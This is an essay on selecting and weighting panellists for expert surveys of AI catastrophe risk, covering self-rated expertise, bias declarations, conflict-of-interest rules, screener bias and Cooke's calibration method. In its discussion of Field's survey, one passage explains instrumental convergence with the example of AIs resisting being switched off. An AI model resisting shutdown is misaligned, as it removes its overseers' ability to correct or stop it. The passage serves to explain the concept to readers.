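The MIT study let panellists rate the severity of a risk only if they claimed to know about it. They made 2,296 such claims across the 24 risks, or more than eight per person. Lack of transparency in AI systems had the most claims (163 people) and environmental harm the fewest (34). Environmental harm was nevertheless one of only five risks that the study put above a 10% chance of catastrophe even if governments and companies take sensible precautions. That estimate came from at most 34 people, all of whom had chosen the subject themselves.

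Routing respondents to questions by their stated expertise keeps them from guessing about things they have never studied. But people who believe that AI will soon help design weapons have a reason to study the subject and then claim expertise in it. Those who find the idea far-fetched will probably study something else, so the rating will leave out their views.

The effect of counting only self-declared specialists depends on how the other panellists would have answered. For dangerous capabilities, 120 panellists claimed expertise and 152 did not. The specialists' mean probability of catastrophe was 21.5%. The mean for the whole panel would have been about 15% if the other 152 had answered 10%, and still 21.5% if they had given the same answers as the specialists.

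The study by Saeri and colleagues allows a partial check, because panellists could also choose up to three risks that most concerned them from the full list, whatever their specialism. Three of the five risks that specialists rated most severe were also among the five that the panel chose most often: weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation and dangerous capabilities. False information and competitive races between developers were in the specialists' top five but not the panel's. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the panel's concerns but only twentieth in severity, so specialists in it seem to have been less worried about it than other panellists. The researchers suggest that risks outside a person's field may stand out more, or that the severity scale missed something people cared about.

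So the top of the ranking probably wasn't due to worried specialists alone. The check can't show whether they raised the percentages, because choosing a concern doesn't involve estimating a probability. The specialists also took part in the wider vote, and everyone on the panel had already chosen to work on AI risk.

The design would have given a better answer if each of the 272 panellists had also rated two risks drawn at random from outside their claimed fields. Every risk would then have had about 23 outside ratings to compare with those of its specialists. This would have lengthened a questionnaire that was already a burden and produced some poorly informed answers, but organisers could have labelled those answers and left them out of the main figure.

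### Field's survey of 111 AI experts

Field's survey shows that splitting respondents by self-reported knowledge can reveal a lot, but that the split is hard to interpret. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme that supported the study.

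Respondents first rated their familiarity with four concepts from machine learning and four from AI safety, from "Never heard of it" to "Know it well". They then rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". Next they read one of four short texts, assigned at random, and rated the statements again. Three of the texts were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article on AI that did not discuss extinction.

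Only 21% of respondents said they knew "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well. The abstract misreports this as the share who had heard of the term. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of AIs with different goals to share sub-goals. For example, an AI built to cure a disease and one built to make money would both have a reason to resist being switched off, because each would do better if it kept running.

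The more familiar respondents were with the idea, the less they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks. The correlation was weak (−0.23), with familiarity accounting for about 5% of the variation in answers, although Field concludes that the link between unfamiliarity and low concern is strong. Some of the gaps look larger. For example, 15% of respondents who knew about "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that become more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

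Ignorance may lower concern, as Field suggests, or concern may lead people to read the literature and pick up its vocabulary. If ignorance were the main cause, reading a warning should raise concern. In Field's reading experiment, answers moved slightly in that direction, but the change was not statistically significant. The experiment could easily have missed a real effect, because each text took under five minutes to read and only 87 people, about 22 per text, got past the reading stage.

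Part of the correlation may come from people's jobs. Safety researchers know the vocabulary and are worried, so even a few of them can strengthen the correlation in a small sample. The table gives the mean agreement of each group before the reading, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
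| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce human-level AI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The split is useful because it shows that all three groups think researchers should be concerned, even though they disagree sharply about whether the risks are overstated. But the groups are very small. The percentages that Field reports for each job match 86 answers exactly, which would mean eight safety researchers and 14 people from industry, with about 25 respondents giving no job. If the question came late in the form, many of those 25 had probably quit the survey before reaching it. Organisers who plan to split their results should ask for plain facts such as employer at the start, and keep questions about attitudes for the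 end, where they can't influence the forecasts.

Field hopes that splitting respondents by job also reduces the effect of self-selection. It can stop one profession from dominating the results, but if worried academics were more likely to reply than relaxed ones, the results for academics still overstate how worried academics are.

If an organiser admitted only respondents who said they knew instrumental convergence at least fairly well, about 23 of Field's 111 would remain, and they would probably be more concerned than the full sample. This could be because not knowing the concept lowers concern, in which case the smaller panel is better informed, or because concerned people are more likely to read about it, in which case the organiser has excluded people for being sceptical. Field's data can't distinguish between these explanations, so it is safer to explain the concept to everyone and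 let them all answer.

### Do people who call themselves experts judge better?

Early Delphi researchers had high hopes for self-ratings. *The Delphi Method, III*, from RAND, the American research institute that developed the method, analysed whether self-ratings could identify more accurate subgroups. Researchers in that programme reported that choosing subgroups this way improved estimates much more than anonymity did. However, their tests typically used almanac-style questions with known answers. People often have a fair sense of whether they know a country's population, but they have had no similar practice at judging how well they can estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe.

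Later work on scientific experts is less encouraging, because it suggests that self-ratings can agree closely with peer ratings without indicating how accurate an expert is. *Expert Status and Performance* compared workshop participants' ratings of their own expertise with their peers' ratings of it, and found correlations of 0.68, 0.68 and 0.85 in three workshops. Peer ratings also rose with years of experience, with correlations of about 0.5. But *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022), a review written for conservation decision-makers, concludes that speciality, experience, age and recommendation by oneself or by peers typically show no correlation with how well experts judge under uncertainty.

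The review also explains that some experts, such as weather forecasters and chess players, do well because their tasks are fairly predictable and they soon find out whether they were right. A panellist estimating the risk of extinction has neither advantage.

Checkable facts about a person's background may predict performance slightly better than self-ratings do. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, a case study in natural resource management, compared 76 participants on seven characteristics. It found no clear difference in performance by affiliation, age, nationality or recruitment method. There was some evidence that the 54 participants who had published a paper or technical report were better calibrated than the 22 who had not, though one apparent difference among seven comparisons could be due to chance.

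The same pattern appears when ordinary people judge AI. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), participants estimated whether a language model had answered questions correctly, then rated their own knowledge of each topic. In the experiments with one model, people who rated their knowledge above 50% scored 0.600 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The others scored 0.579, and the researchers found no evidence of a real difference.

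None of these studies tested members of an AI risk panel, and the results may also differ for long-range forecasts. Even an accurate self-rating might measure knowledge of AI rather than skill at forecasting. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the AI Impacts team acknowledges that its respondents are experts in AI but, as far as it knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting. Self-ratings are still a reasonable way to avoid asking people about subjects they have never studied, but there is much weaker evidence for giving someone's probability extra weight because they call themselves an expert.

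### Can people report their own bias?

Asking people whether their judgement is impaired is harder than asking what they know. Psychologists use the term "bias blind spot" for the belief that one is far less biased than others, and *Developing the Bias Blind Spot* describes it as pervasive in adults. So a panellist can sincerely deny being biased and be wrong.

In three large studies, Wang and Jeon (2020, *Bias in bias recognition*) found that participants attributed more bias to other people than to themselves, both bias from existing beliefs and bias from social prejudice. In the first two studies, the gap was especially large among those who most firmly believed that such biases exist. This is a reason to doubt that panelists well read in the psychology of judgement will notice and correct their own biases.

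In the third study, participants made predictions about themselves and others at the same time, and the gap between the two faded. Organisers could copy this by asking respondents, in a single question, how much a financial stake would sway a typical colleague and how much it sways them. A smaller gap means people are applying a more even standard, but it doesn't prove they have identified their own biases correctly.

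Asking only about colleagues may also help. *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey about when computers might have experiences of their own, asked participants to predict the median answer of their own expert group. One participant pointed out that specialists in digital minds would probably give higher estimates because of who chooses to enter the field. This is only one comment, but few people would volunteer the same thought about their own forecast.

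### When standing aside makes a panel worse

Some organisers may still want to ask candidates with impaired judgement to say so and withdraw. Whether this helps depends on who withdraws. Suppose 40 of 100 candidates have impaired judgement ("biased", for short) and 60 do not.

| Who declares bias and leaves | Biased who leave | Unbiased who leave | Panel left | Biased share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
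| Nobody | 0 of 40 | 0 of 60 | 100 | 40% |
| Mostly the biased | 20 of 40 (50%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 74 | 27% |
| Both at the same rate | 4 of 40 (10%) | 6 of 60 (10%) | 90 | 40% |
| Mostly the unbiased | 4 of 40 (10%) | 18 of 60 (30%) | 78 | 46% |

Self-exclusion reduces the biased share of a panel only if biased people declare themselves biased at a higher rate than unbiased people do, however many of each there were at the start. If a panel starts with B biased and U unbiased people, and proportions p and q of these groups declare a bias and leave, the ratio of biased to unbiased people changes from B/U to B(1 − p)/[U(1 − q)]. The new ratio is smaller only if p is greater than q. If the rates are equal, the panel shrinks but the biased share stays the same.

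Organisers can't observe p or q, since that would require knowing who is biased, but q may sometimes be larger than p. A scrupulous researcher may withdraw because of one small grant from years ago, while a colleague whose whole career depends on the answer believes they are judging only by the evidence. Candidates who want to push the result in some direction also have a motive to stay silent if declaring a bias means leaving the panel. The psychological studies don't settle whether q is larger, because they show that people in general under-report their own bias, not that the most biased people under-report it most.

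Asking for facts reduces the problem, because a person can report owning shares in an AI company without admitting to any bias. The rule still applies, with p and q now being the proportions of biased and unbiased people who own shares and say so. Excluding people who report shares lowers the proportion of biased people on the panel only if biased people are more likely than unbiased people to own and report them. This seems likely for large shareholdings, but much less clear for a looser criterion such as "has publicly expressed a view on AI risk", which would exclude most of the people who have thought hardest about it.

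Excluding people who are in fact biased can still make the estimate worse if the biases point in different directions. Suppose 60 unbiased candidates put the risk at 5%, 20 biased candidates put it at 9% and another 20 biased candidates put it at 1%. The mean is 5%. If the 20 who exaggerate the risk all declare their bias and leave, the biased share falls from 40% to 25%, but the mean drops to 4% because the 20 who understate the risk remain.

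Organisers can avoid most of these losses by collecting everyone's forecast first, asking about interests and bias afterwards, and publishing the result both with and without the people who declared something. Nobody is removed for declaring an interest or bias, so respondents don't have to hide one to stay on the panel. The gap between the two figures shows how much the people who declared something changed the result, though both figures will still include any bias that people did not declare.

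## Having other people screen the panel

Screening based on people's own answers misses those who don't notice their bias or prefer not to mention it. Organisers can instead have other people decide who joins the panel and who stays on it. Colleagues and committees can check a CV, look up a directorship and notice habits of mind that the person can't see. But they also have their own opinions about AI risk, and may take disagreement with those opinions as a sign of incompetence.

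### How group screening works

In peer nomination, organisers ask people in the field to name colleagues whose judgement they would trust on the question. They count the nominations and admit everyone who receives more than a set number. In snowball recruitment, one suggestion can be enough for an invitation, but here several people have to name the same candidate. The count measures a candidate's reputation only among the people the organisers asked.

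Organisers can also vet candidates themselves by comparing each person's record with written criteria. A criterion such as "serious engagement with the subject" leaves them far more discretion than one such as "two years in a relevant role". That discretion could bias the selection, because organisers may already have an idea of how the results should look.

A committee that isn't running the study usually reviews candidates' interests. Candidates fill in a form about their jobs, shareholdings, grants and public statements. The committee checks the form against its rules, then admits the person, admits them and publishes the interest, limits their role, or turns them down.

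Finally, organisers can remove a member after the study has started, for instance because the member keeps arguing for one side when the job is to weigh both. This needs the most care, because the organisers may already have seen the member's answers.

Putting any of these decisions to a vote can exclude a minority entirely. Suppose 70% of a field belongs to one camp and 30% to another, and organisers draw a five-person screening committee at random. The larger camp will have a majority on about 84% of such committees. If members vote only for their own side, each of those committees will admit nobody from the smaller camp, and the panel will agree completely even though the field is divided. Real screeners are less partisan, but requiring them to give a reason for each rejection is still safer than a vote.

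### The National Academies' conflict-of-interest rules

The US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine advise the government through committees of volunteer experts, and have long had written rules about who may sit on them. The National Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003) defined a conflict of interest as any interest, usually financial, that "could significantly impair the individual's objectivity" or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. Because of the word "could", the Academies only had to decide whether the interest might sway a person in that position, so they could turn a candidate down without accusing them of anything.

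The current rules dropped that wording. Under the National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021), a candidate has a conflict if the committee's work could directly and predictably affect their own financial interests or those of a partner or dependent child. The same applies if it could affect an organisation that employs them, pays them for advice, has them on its board or uses them as an expert witness. Research funding from such an organisation also counts, unless it awarded the money on merit and put no restrictions on the work. Assets worth less than $15,000 and diversified funds don't count. These are mostly questions of fact, so two reviewers are more likely to agree on them than on how objective somebody is.

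The Academies can appoint a candidate with a conflict only if they can't find anyone else who has the expertise, is available and is free of conflict. They must then publish the conflict on their website when the committee forms, and again in its report.

The Academies are more lenient about strong opinions. They may appoint someone who has taken a public stand, or who belongs to a group that has, but only if that person is open to changing their mind in response to new evidence. They may then need to add members with contrasting views. Members must disclose any publications from the past five years that take a position on a central issue, and any ties in that period to organisations with a financial stake or a public position.

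Much of this screening depends on members reporting their own ties. In 2017, after it emerged that some members had not disclosed links with industry, the Academies decided to print members' conflicts of interest in their reports (Taylor, *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*). The watchdog group POGO (2021) objected that the new policy still fails to keep out people with potentially problematic interests.

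Other interests fall outside the financial rule. The Animal Welfare Institute's *National Academies’ Curious Conflict of Interest Criteria* concerns a committee that was to judge whether medical research still needs monkeys and other primates. Ten of the committee's 13 provisional members had used animals in their own research. The institute is an advocacy group with a clear view of the right answer, but its complaint is reasonable. A scientist who owns no relevant shares may still have spent a career acquiring skills that would be less valuable if the committee answered no. Only the policy's requirement for a balance of perspectives can deal with that. Machine-learning researchers judging whether machine learning is dangerous are in much the same position.

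If applied to an AI risk panel, the financial rule would also affect the two sides unequally. It would exclude an employee of an AI company but would normally admit, subject to disclosure, an employee of a charity that campaigns to halt AI development. This is because the charity has no profits for regulation to reduce.

Most surveys have little reason to copy the Academies' ban. A government agency may adopt an Academies committee's recommendations, which can directly affect a company's earnings. One anonymous answer among 272 has no such effect, so disclosure is probably enough. A panel of ten that advises a regulator has more reason to adopt the ban.

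### Advocates and evaluators in earthquake studies

Builders of nuclear plants need to know how often the ground will shake beyond a given strength. Severe earthquakes are rare, and specialists have competing models, often their own. The people who know most about a model are therefore often the people with the greatest attachment to it. The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) developed a procedure for this in the 1990s, which studies for US nuclear plants now use. Instead of looking for experts without attachments, it gives committed and uncommitted experts different jobs. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, set out the roles in guidance from 2018:

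- Proponent experts argue for a particular model and defend it against challenge. They take no part in deciding how much weight it gets.
- Resource experts present data and explain its limits without recommending a model.
- Evaluators question both groups, then build the hazard model and decide how much weight each competing interpretation gets. The guidance calls them the Technical Integration Team.
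- Peer reviewers follow the project throughout and judge whether the evaluators have justified their choices. They don't have to agree with those choices.

Evaluators may have published models of their own, but they have to be willing to criticise them as they would any other model. They can also act as proponents for a session and then return to being impartial, provided everyone present knows they have changed roles. The NRC reports that evaluators who did this were willing to reveal weaknesses in their own models, and that some even proposed dropping them. It gives no figures, so this is practical experience rather than a test of the method.

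If an evaluator repeatedly favours one side, the team leader must first raise the problem with them, then remove them from the team if they can't or won't change. The removed evaluator could still argue the same case as a proponent, so the study doesn't have to lose the argument. Financial ties don't automatically disqualify anyone, but documenting them is good practice. Evaluators may reject a model outright, but they must explain why in writing.

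| Candidate | National Academies committee | SSHAC study |
|---|---|---|
| Has a financial stake in the outcome | Can't join unless nobody suitable is free of conflict; the Academies then publish the conflict | Can take part; the project should document the interest |
| Has published a strong opinion | Can join if open to changing it, and must disclose the publication | Can argue for it as a proponent, or evaluate it if willing to criticise it |
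| Won't consider other opinions | Can't join | Can't remain an evaluator; can be a proponent if willing to admit the model's limits |

The procedure is weak in how it assigns roles. The sponsor picks the project manager, who then picks the chair of the peer reviewers and helps pick the leaders of the evaluating teams. A sponsor who wanted a convenient answer could influence both the people doing the work and those checking it. The NRC also accepts that no quantitative test can show whether the final model captures the range of defensible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on the procedure and the reviewers' endorsement.

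A small AI panel could borrow the division of roles. People with well-known and opposite positions, such as Yampolskiy and LeCun, could each present their case, and a separate group would question them and give the probabilities. The organisers would still have to find that group. Choosing people whose estimates seem moderate, at 5% or so, wouldn't ensure that they were open to persuasion, because someone can hold a middling opinion as stubbornly as an extreme one. The method also takes workshops and months of work, which rules it out for a survey of thousands.

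### What AI studies ask and publish

Saeri and colleagues' MIT Delphi study was much less strict, and its entry rule had no condition about interests. The five members of the core team declare no competing interests. For everyone else, Saeri and colleagues warn only that some panellists may have commercial or policy interests, without giving names or numbers. The "may" is too cautious, since nine panellists came from frontier AI companies.

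Readers can learn little about shares or consulting work from the published list of authors' employers, and more than 20 authors give their affiliation as "Independent". The team adds that nobody with a competing interest took part in the design or analysis, which protects the calculations but not the answers they are based on.

Under a separate rule, the Academies let someone who works for a study's sponsor serve only if that person brings unique expertise, has no part in the sponsor's decisions about the work, and would not even appear to compromise the study's independence. The MIT paper doesn't make clear whether the two listed authors from its funder, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, were panellists.

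LEAP treats some industry ties as a qualification. It seeks out employees of AI companies, whose jobs would normally bar them from an Academies committee on AI regulation. This approach suits forecasts of AI progress, and LEAP can report these employees' answers separately.

Asking panellists about their interests, publishing those interests and excluding people because of them are separate decisions. Organisers can ask everyone without excluding anyone. Publishing is harder when they have promised anonymity, since "employee of a frontier AI company, based in Oceania" may describe a single person. They can avoid identifying anyone by publishing totals, for example that 31 panellists own shares in AI companies.

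Undisclosed interests have already caused a dispute in AI policy. In 2024, seventeen authors published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should demand strong evidence of a risk before taking far-reaching measures. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) points out that five of the seventeen had company ties that the article did not mention. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the others had co-founded companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. In October 2024, a note was added to the article saying that "several authors" had other affiliations and were giving their personal views, but it didn't name those authors or the companies.

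Casper and colleagues were arguing against the article, so they had a reason to look for faults, but anyone can check the affiliations. The affiliations show why a vague disclaimer isn't enough, even though they don't show that the five had changed their views to suit their companies. A reader can't tell whether "other affiliations" means an unpaid seat on a charity's board or a large shareholding. The same disclosure standard would apply to the critics. Casper is a listed author of the MIT study, and if he were a member of an Academies committee on AI regulation, the committee would have to disclose *Pitfalls* because it takes a position on a central issue.

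Even full disclosure can fail to reveal how money affects a field. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call the disclosure norms for technology research lenient and describe industrial selection, in which a company funds researchers whose sincere views already suit it and then leaves them alone. The funding helps them publish more, win promotion and become prominent enough that organisers want them on a panel. They could all truthfully declare that the money had never changed their minds. A wealthy donor who worries about AI could shift a field in the opposite direction in the same way. A committee that examines candidates one at a time won't notice either effect.

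### When screeners judge the conclusion

Suppose ten candidates put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.5, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 10, 20, 40 and 70%. Their median is 6.5%. A screener who thinks everyone below 10% is naive would keep four of them, with a median of 30%. A screener who thinks everyone at 10% or above is an alarmist would keep the other six, with a median of 2.5%. The first panel's median is twelve times the second's, and each panel appears to agree more than the ten candidates did.

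Hardly anyone would write down a rule like that. It is more likely to come in through a criterion that sounds like a test of skill. In an online discussion of existential risk estimates, one commenter wrote that they mostly pay attention to people who have shown they can "reason seriously about weird futures", and that they could think of nobody who had shown this and also put the risk under about 10%. They later wondered about one possible exception. The commenter was talking about whom to read, but a panel organiser could easily think the same way.

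The criterion is reasonable in itself, because estimating this risk means thinking through situations that have never occurred, and some clever people refuse to do this or do it badly. It is a fair test if screeners can apply it without knowing the candidate's estimate, and if someone with a low estimate can pass. For example, organisers could ask every candidate to assume that by 2040 AI systems do all intellectual work better than people, and to describe how this might end badly and what might prevent that. Candidates would pass if they worked through the consequences, even if they still put the risk at 1%, and fail if they replied only that the scenario will never happen.

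Screening becomes circular when the screener judges someone to be serious because they gave a high estimate of AI risk. The claim "No serious person is below 10%" is then true by definition and provides no information about AI.

A less obvious problem, raised in a reply in the same discussion, is that people who expect the future to be fairly ordinary, or who think nobody can do much about the distant future, have little reason to spend years writing about it. They may be able to reason about strange scenarios without ever having shown it. The person who replied said they had likewise never shown that they could think seriously about tax policy, because they believed other subjects mattered more. They also listed several researchers they considered capable whose published figures seemed to imply a risk below 10%.

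Requiring written evidence of expertise can heavily skew a panel. Suppose that out of 200 equally capable people, 100 have high estimates of the risk and 100 have low ones. If 50 of the first group have written about AI catastrophe but only five of the second, a screener with this requirement will select a panel in which 91% have high estimates. Hiding the estimates from the screener wouldn't help, because the imbalance comes from who has written anything. Setting everyone the same short exercise would reduce it, since people could show their ability without having written about the subject.

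The commenter might still be right that careful thought leads to higher estimates. To look for signs of this, organisers could hide the estimates from screeners while they mark the exercises, then check whether people with better marks gave higher estimates. A clear pattern would be some evidence for the commenter's view, unless the exercise favoured people who already knew the arguments for being worried about AI.

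A screener could also do the reverse and dismiss everyone with a high estimate. They may take an estimate of 40% as proof that someone has read too much science fiction or been swayed by anxious peers, and then say that no level-headed expert is worried. A more respectable rule would admit only people who have published empirical evidence of harm from AI, but it would tend to exclude those who fear systems that nobody has built yet, because they would have less evidence to show. Casper and colleagues similarly argue that governments that insist on existing evidence before regulating AI will neglect dangers that are unprecedented or hard to measure.

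A panel on vaccines can fairly turn away a doctor who denies that germs cause disease, because the evidence on that point is overwhelming. No such evidence separates a 2% risk of AI catastrophe from a 20% one. Organisers can still reject plain errors of reasoning, such as giving extinction a higher probability by 2050 than by 2100, which both optimists and pessimists can make. Organisers should ask about an answer of exactly 0% or 100% before treating it as an error, because the person may have rounded.

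Organisers can also test whether screeners are judging candidates by their estimates. They could take a candidate's written reasoning that is compatible with a wide range of estimates, attach an estimate of 2% to one copy and 40% to another, and give the copies to different screeners. A consistent gap in the verdicts across enough such pairs would show that the estimates were affecting the screeners' judgments.

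### Whether respected experts judge better

Peer nomination makes sense only if the people whom colleagues respect also give better estimates. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, distinguish two meanings of "expert": a person whose opinion gets extra weight because of qualifications, experience and other signs of authority, and a person who makes accurate forecasts. A panel on AI risk needs accurate forecasters, but screeners mostly see signs of authority.

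Rae and Alexander describe three advantages an expert might have: private information, a deep understanding of causes, and general skill at forecasting. Colleagues can often notice the first two. Someone who has worked with a researcher will know whether the researcher understands how companies train AI models. But few colleagues have seen that researcher's forecasts scored. Rae and Alexander also argue that every kind of expertise is weakest when there is little relevant history and nobody understands the causes well. Human extinction by AI is an extreme example.

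There is little direct evidence on whether experts rated highly by their peers have better judgement, and what exists gives little support to the idea. The conservation review *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* found that peer recommendation was as poor a guide to judgement as self-recommendation. Research comparing the risk estimates of experts and lay people is of limited help. Rae and Alexander cite an examination of eight such studies, in which the two groups often gave different estimates, but none of the studies showed whose were more accurate.

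They also warn that when researchers choose the "correct" answers themselves, experts may score well because they share the researchers' assumptions. Peer ratings could have the same problem, since colleagues may rate someone highly for agreeing with them rather than for having good judgement.

This does not mean that respected experts are worse than others. Peer ratings are a sensible way to check whether a candidate knows the subject, but they are a poor reason to give someone's probability estimate extra weight and a worse reason to exclude a person whom colleagues find eccentric. Test questions with known answers come closer to measuring judgement, though they also have problems.

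### Rules for a fairer screen

Organisers should settle the criteria before anyone sees an estimate. For each criterion, they should write down what counts as evidence, who decides, and whether failing it means exclusion, a limited role or just disclosure. Two people can then separately apply the draft criteria to 20 old CVs. If they often disagree, the wording is too vague. It also helps to ask which side of the debate each criterion will affect more. A rule against company employees may be defensible, but organisers should have to justify it before they know how it changes the result.

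The people doing the screening should not know the candidates' estimates. The simplest way to ensure this is to collect the estimates first and store them where the screeners can't open them. Earthquake studies take a similar precaution by limiting what experts see of the early results. A sponsor may already have chosen a reactor design that can withstand only a certain amount of shaking, and experts who saw the hazard figures halfway through might shift their estimates towards a level the design can withstand. The NRC therefore recommends showing them early results only in scaled form, so that they can see which issues matter but not the actual level of shaking.

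Blinding is harder with famous candidates, because most screeners in the field will know roughly what they think. For these candidates, organisers can use criteria that need no judgement, such as years in a role, and have someone outside the field check whether each candidate meets them. If screeners have to read a candidate's articles to see how the candidate responds to objections, an assistant can black out the probabilities first, although the tone may still reveal the candidate's views.

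Organisers should also log every exclusion with its reason, as in this invented example:

| Candidate | When | Reason and evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 014 | Before the study | CV shows eight months in a relevant role; the rule requires two years | Two organisers did not admit |
| 052 | Before the study | Declared a job at an AI company | Committee admitted and published the interest |
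| 077 | Round 2 | Posted comments under three names and continued after a warning | Independent chair removed; organisers kept the Round 1 answers on file |

Organisers should tell anyone who is screened out why and give them a chance to reply, which will catch simple mistakes such as an out-of-date CV. If people can be removed during a study, organisers should also allow this only for conduct that they listed in advance, and leave the decision to someone who hasn't seen the person's answers.

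Once the log is complete, the organisers can open the stored estimates and publish the median for the people they admitted next to the median for those they turned away. If these medians are 10% and 1%, the screen greatly affected the result. It may still have been justified, for instance if most of the people turned away had never worked on AI. Readers can use the logged reasons to judge whether it was.

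## Screening by tested forecasting performance

Self-ratings and the respect of colleagues are poor guides to how well someone estimates uncertain things. Organisers can measure that skill directly by asking candidates questions with factual answers and scoring the replies. They can then admit only the people who do well, or admit everyone and give better scorers more weight in the pooled estimate. Scoring against facts leaves screeners less room to favour candidates who share their views on AI. But someone still has to choose the questions, and no test can include a scored question about human extinction.

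### Questions that have answers

Some tests use seed questions, whose answers the organisers know and the candidates don't. Suppose a laboratory has measured how often each of 12 AI models refuses a dangerous request, and will publish the results next month. Organisers with early access could ask candidates for the median refusal rate and mark their answers immediately. Seed questions work best with unpublished data, since candidates can look up published answers.

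Other questions are about the near future, such as the best score on a particular AI benchmark by December. Nobody can look up the answers, but the organisers have to wait for the results and word the questions carefully. In a LEAP survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count because Anthropic had already released them, so a panellist who had foreseen a government crackdown would get no credit for it on this question.

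The easiest way to screen for forecasting skill is to use results from a test that someone else has already run. Superforecasters earned their title in the Good Judgment Project, a team that competed in a US government tournament on geopolitical questions. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that the project beat the official control group by 60% in its first year and 78% in its second. It also did 25 to 30% better than a prediction market of intelligence professionals with access to classified information.

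Identifying skilled forecasters takes a large pool. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) advise tournament designers with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters and roughly 100 questions. AI experts are too few and too busy for this. Hardly any of them have had a forecast scored, so a panel that requires a forecasting record will consist mostly of generalists.

The mix of questions can also decide who passes. Suppose one candidate doubts most predicted changes and gives 10% to every question of the form "Will this happen by December?", while another expects rapid change and always gives 60%. If two of 20 events happen, their average Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.34, where lower is better. If 12 happen, the scores are 0.49 and 0.24. Neither candidate has distinguished one question from another, so which one scores better depends only on how many of the chosen events happened. A test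 made up of unlikely disasters will favour people who expect little to change, and they may also give low estimates of AI risk. Organisers should also include some fast-moving trends and publish the full list of questions.

### Cooke's method

Many organisers prefer to weight experts by their scores rather than exclude anyone. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology set out the best-known way to do this in his 1991 book *Experts in Uncertainty*. Analysts have since applied the method to subjects such as nuclear accidents and volcanic eruptions.

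Each expert answers a set of seed questions, usually ten or more, about quantities such as a cost or a failure rate. For each question, the expert gives 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles, the values that the true number has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, in the expert's judgment. These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals. Over many questions, the true numbers should fall in a calibrated expert's intervals with frequencies p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

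Let s be the share of true answers that actually fell in each interval over N questions. The mismatch between s and p is

I = Σ s ln(s/p),

where the sum runs over the four intervals and an empty interval contributes zero. I is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. For a calibrated expert answering independent questions, 2NI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom. (There are four shares, but they have to add up to 1, so only three can vary freely.) The expert's calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a chi-square variable would be at least as large as the observed 2NI.

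The table works this through for two experts who each answered ten questions.

| Where the true answer fell | Expected share | Expert A: count | Expert A: s ln(s/p) | Expert B: count | Expert B: s ln(s/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below the 5% value | 0.05 | 1 | 0.069 | 3 | 0.538 |
| Between 5% and 50% | 0.45 | 4 | −0.047 | 3 | −0.122 |
| Between 50% and 95% | 0.45 | 5 | 0.053 | 2 | −0.162 |
| Above the 95% value | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.277 |
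| I | | | 0.075 | | 0.531 |
| 2NI | | | 1.50 | | 10.62 |
| Calibration score | | | 0.68 | | 0.014 |

Expert B gave ranges meant to contain 90% of the answers, but half the answers fell outside them. A calibrated expert would do that badly only about 1.4% of the time. A calibrated expert would do at least as badly as Expert A about 68% of the time, but this is not the probability that Expert A is calibrated. With only ten questions, the chi-square curve is a rough approximation because the expected count in each outer interval is only 0.5.

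An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score that rewards narrow ones. For each question, the analyst takes a range that covers every expert's values and the true answer, and extends it, usually by 10% at each end. If r is the share of the extended range that lies in each of an expert's four intervals, the information score is Σ p ln(p/r), averaged over the questions. For example, if the extended range runs from 0 to 100, an expert who gives 20, 50 and 80 scores 0.23, and one who gives 40, 50 and 60 scores 1.15. For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, analysts measure r on a logarithmic scale.

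An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score. Suppose Expert A has a calibration score of about 0.68 and averages 0.23 on information, while Expert B has a calibration score of about 0.014 and averages 1.15 on information. The products are about 0.156 and 0.016. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give Expert A 91% of the weight and Expert B 9%. Expert B's information score is five times as high, but calibration scores can differ by a factor of hundreds, so calibration usually determines the weights.

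Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight. With a cutoff of 0.05, Expert A alone would determine the result. Organisers can fix the cutoff in advance, or try every possible cutoff and keep the one that makes the pooled answer score best on the seed questions. The analyst then takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions for the questions nobody can yet answer.

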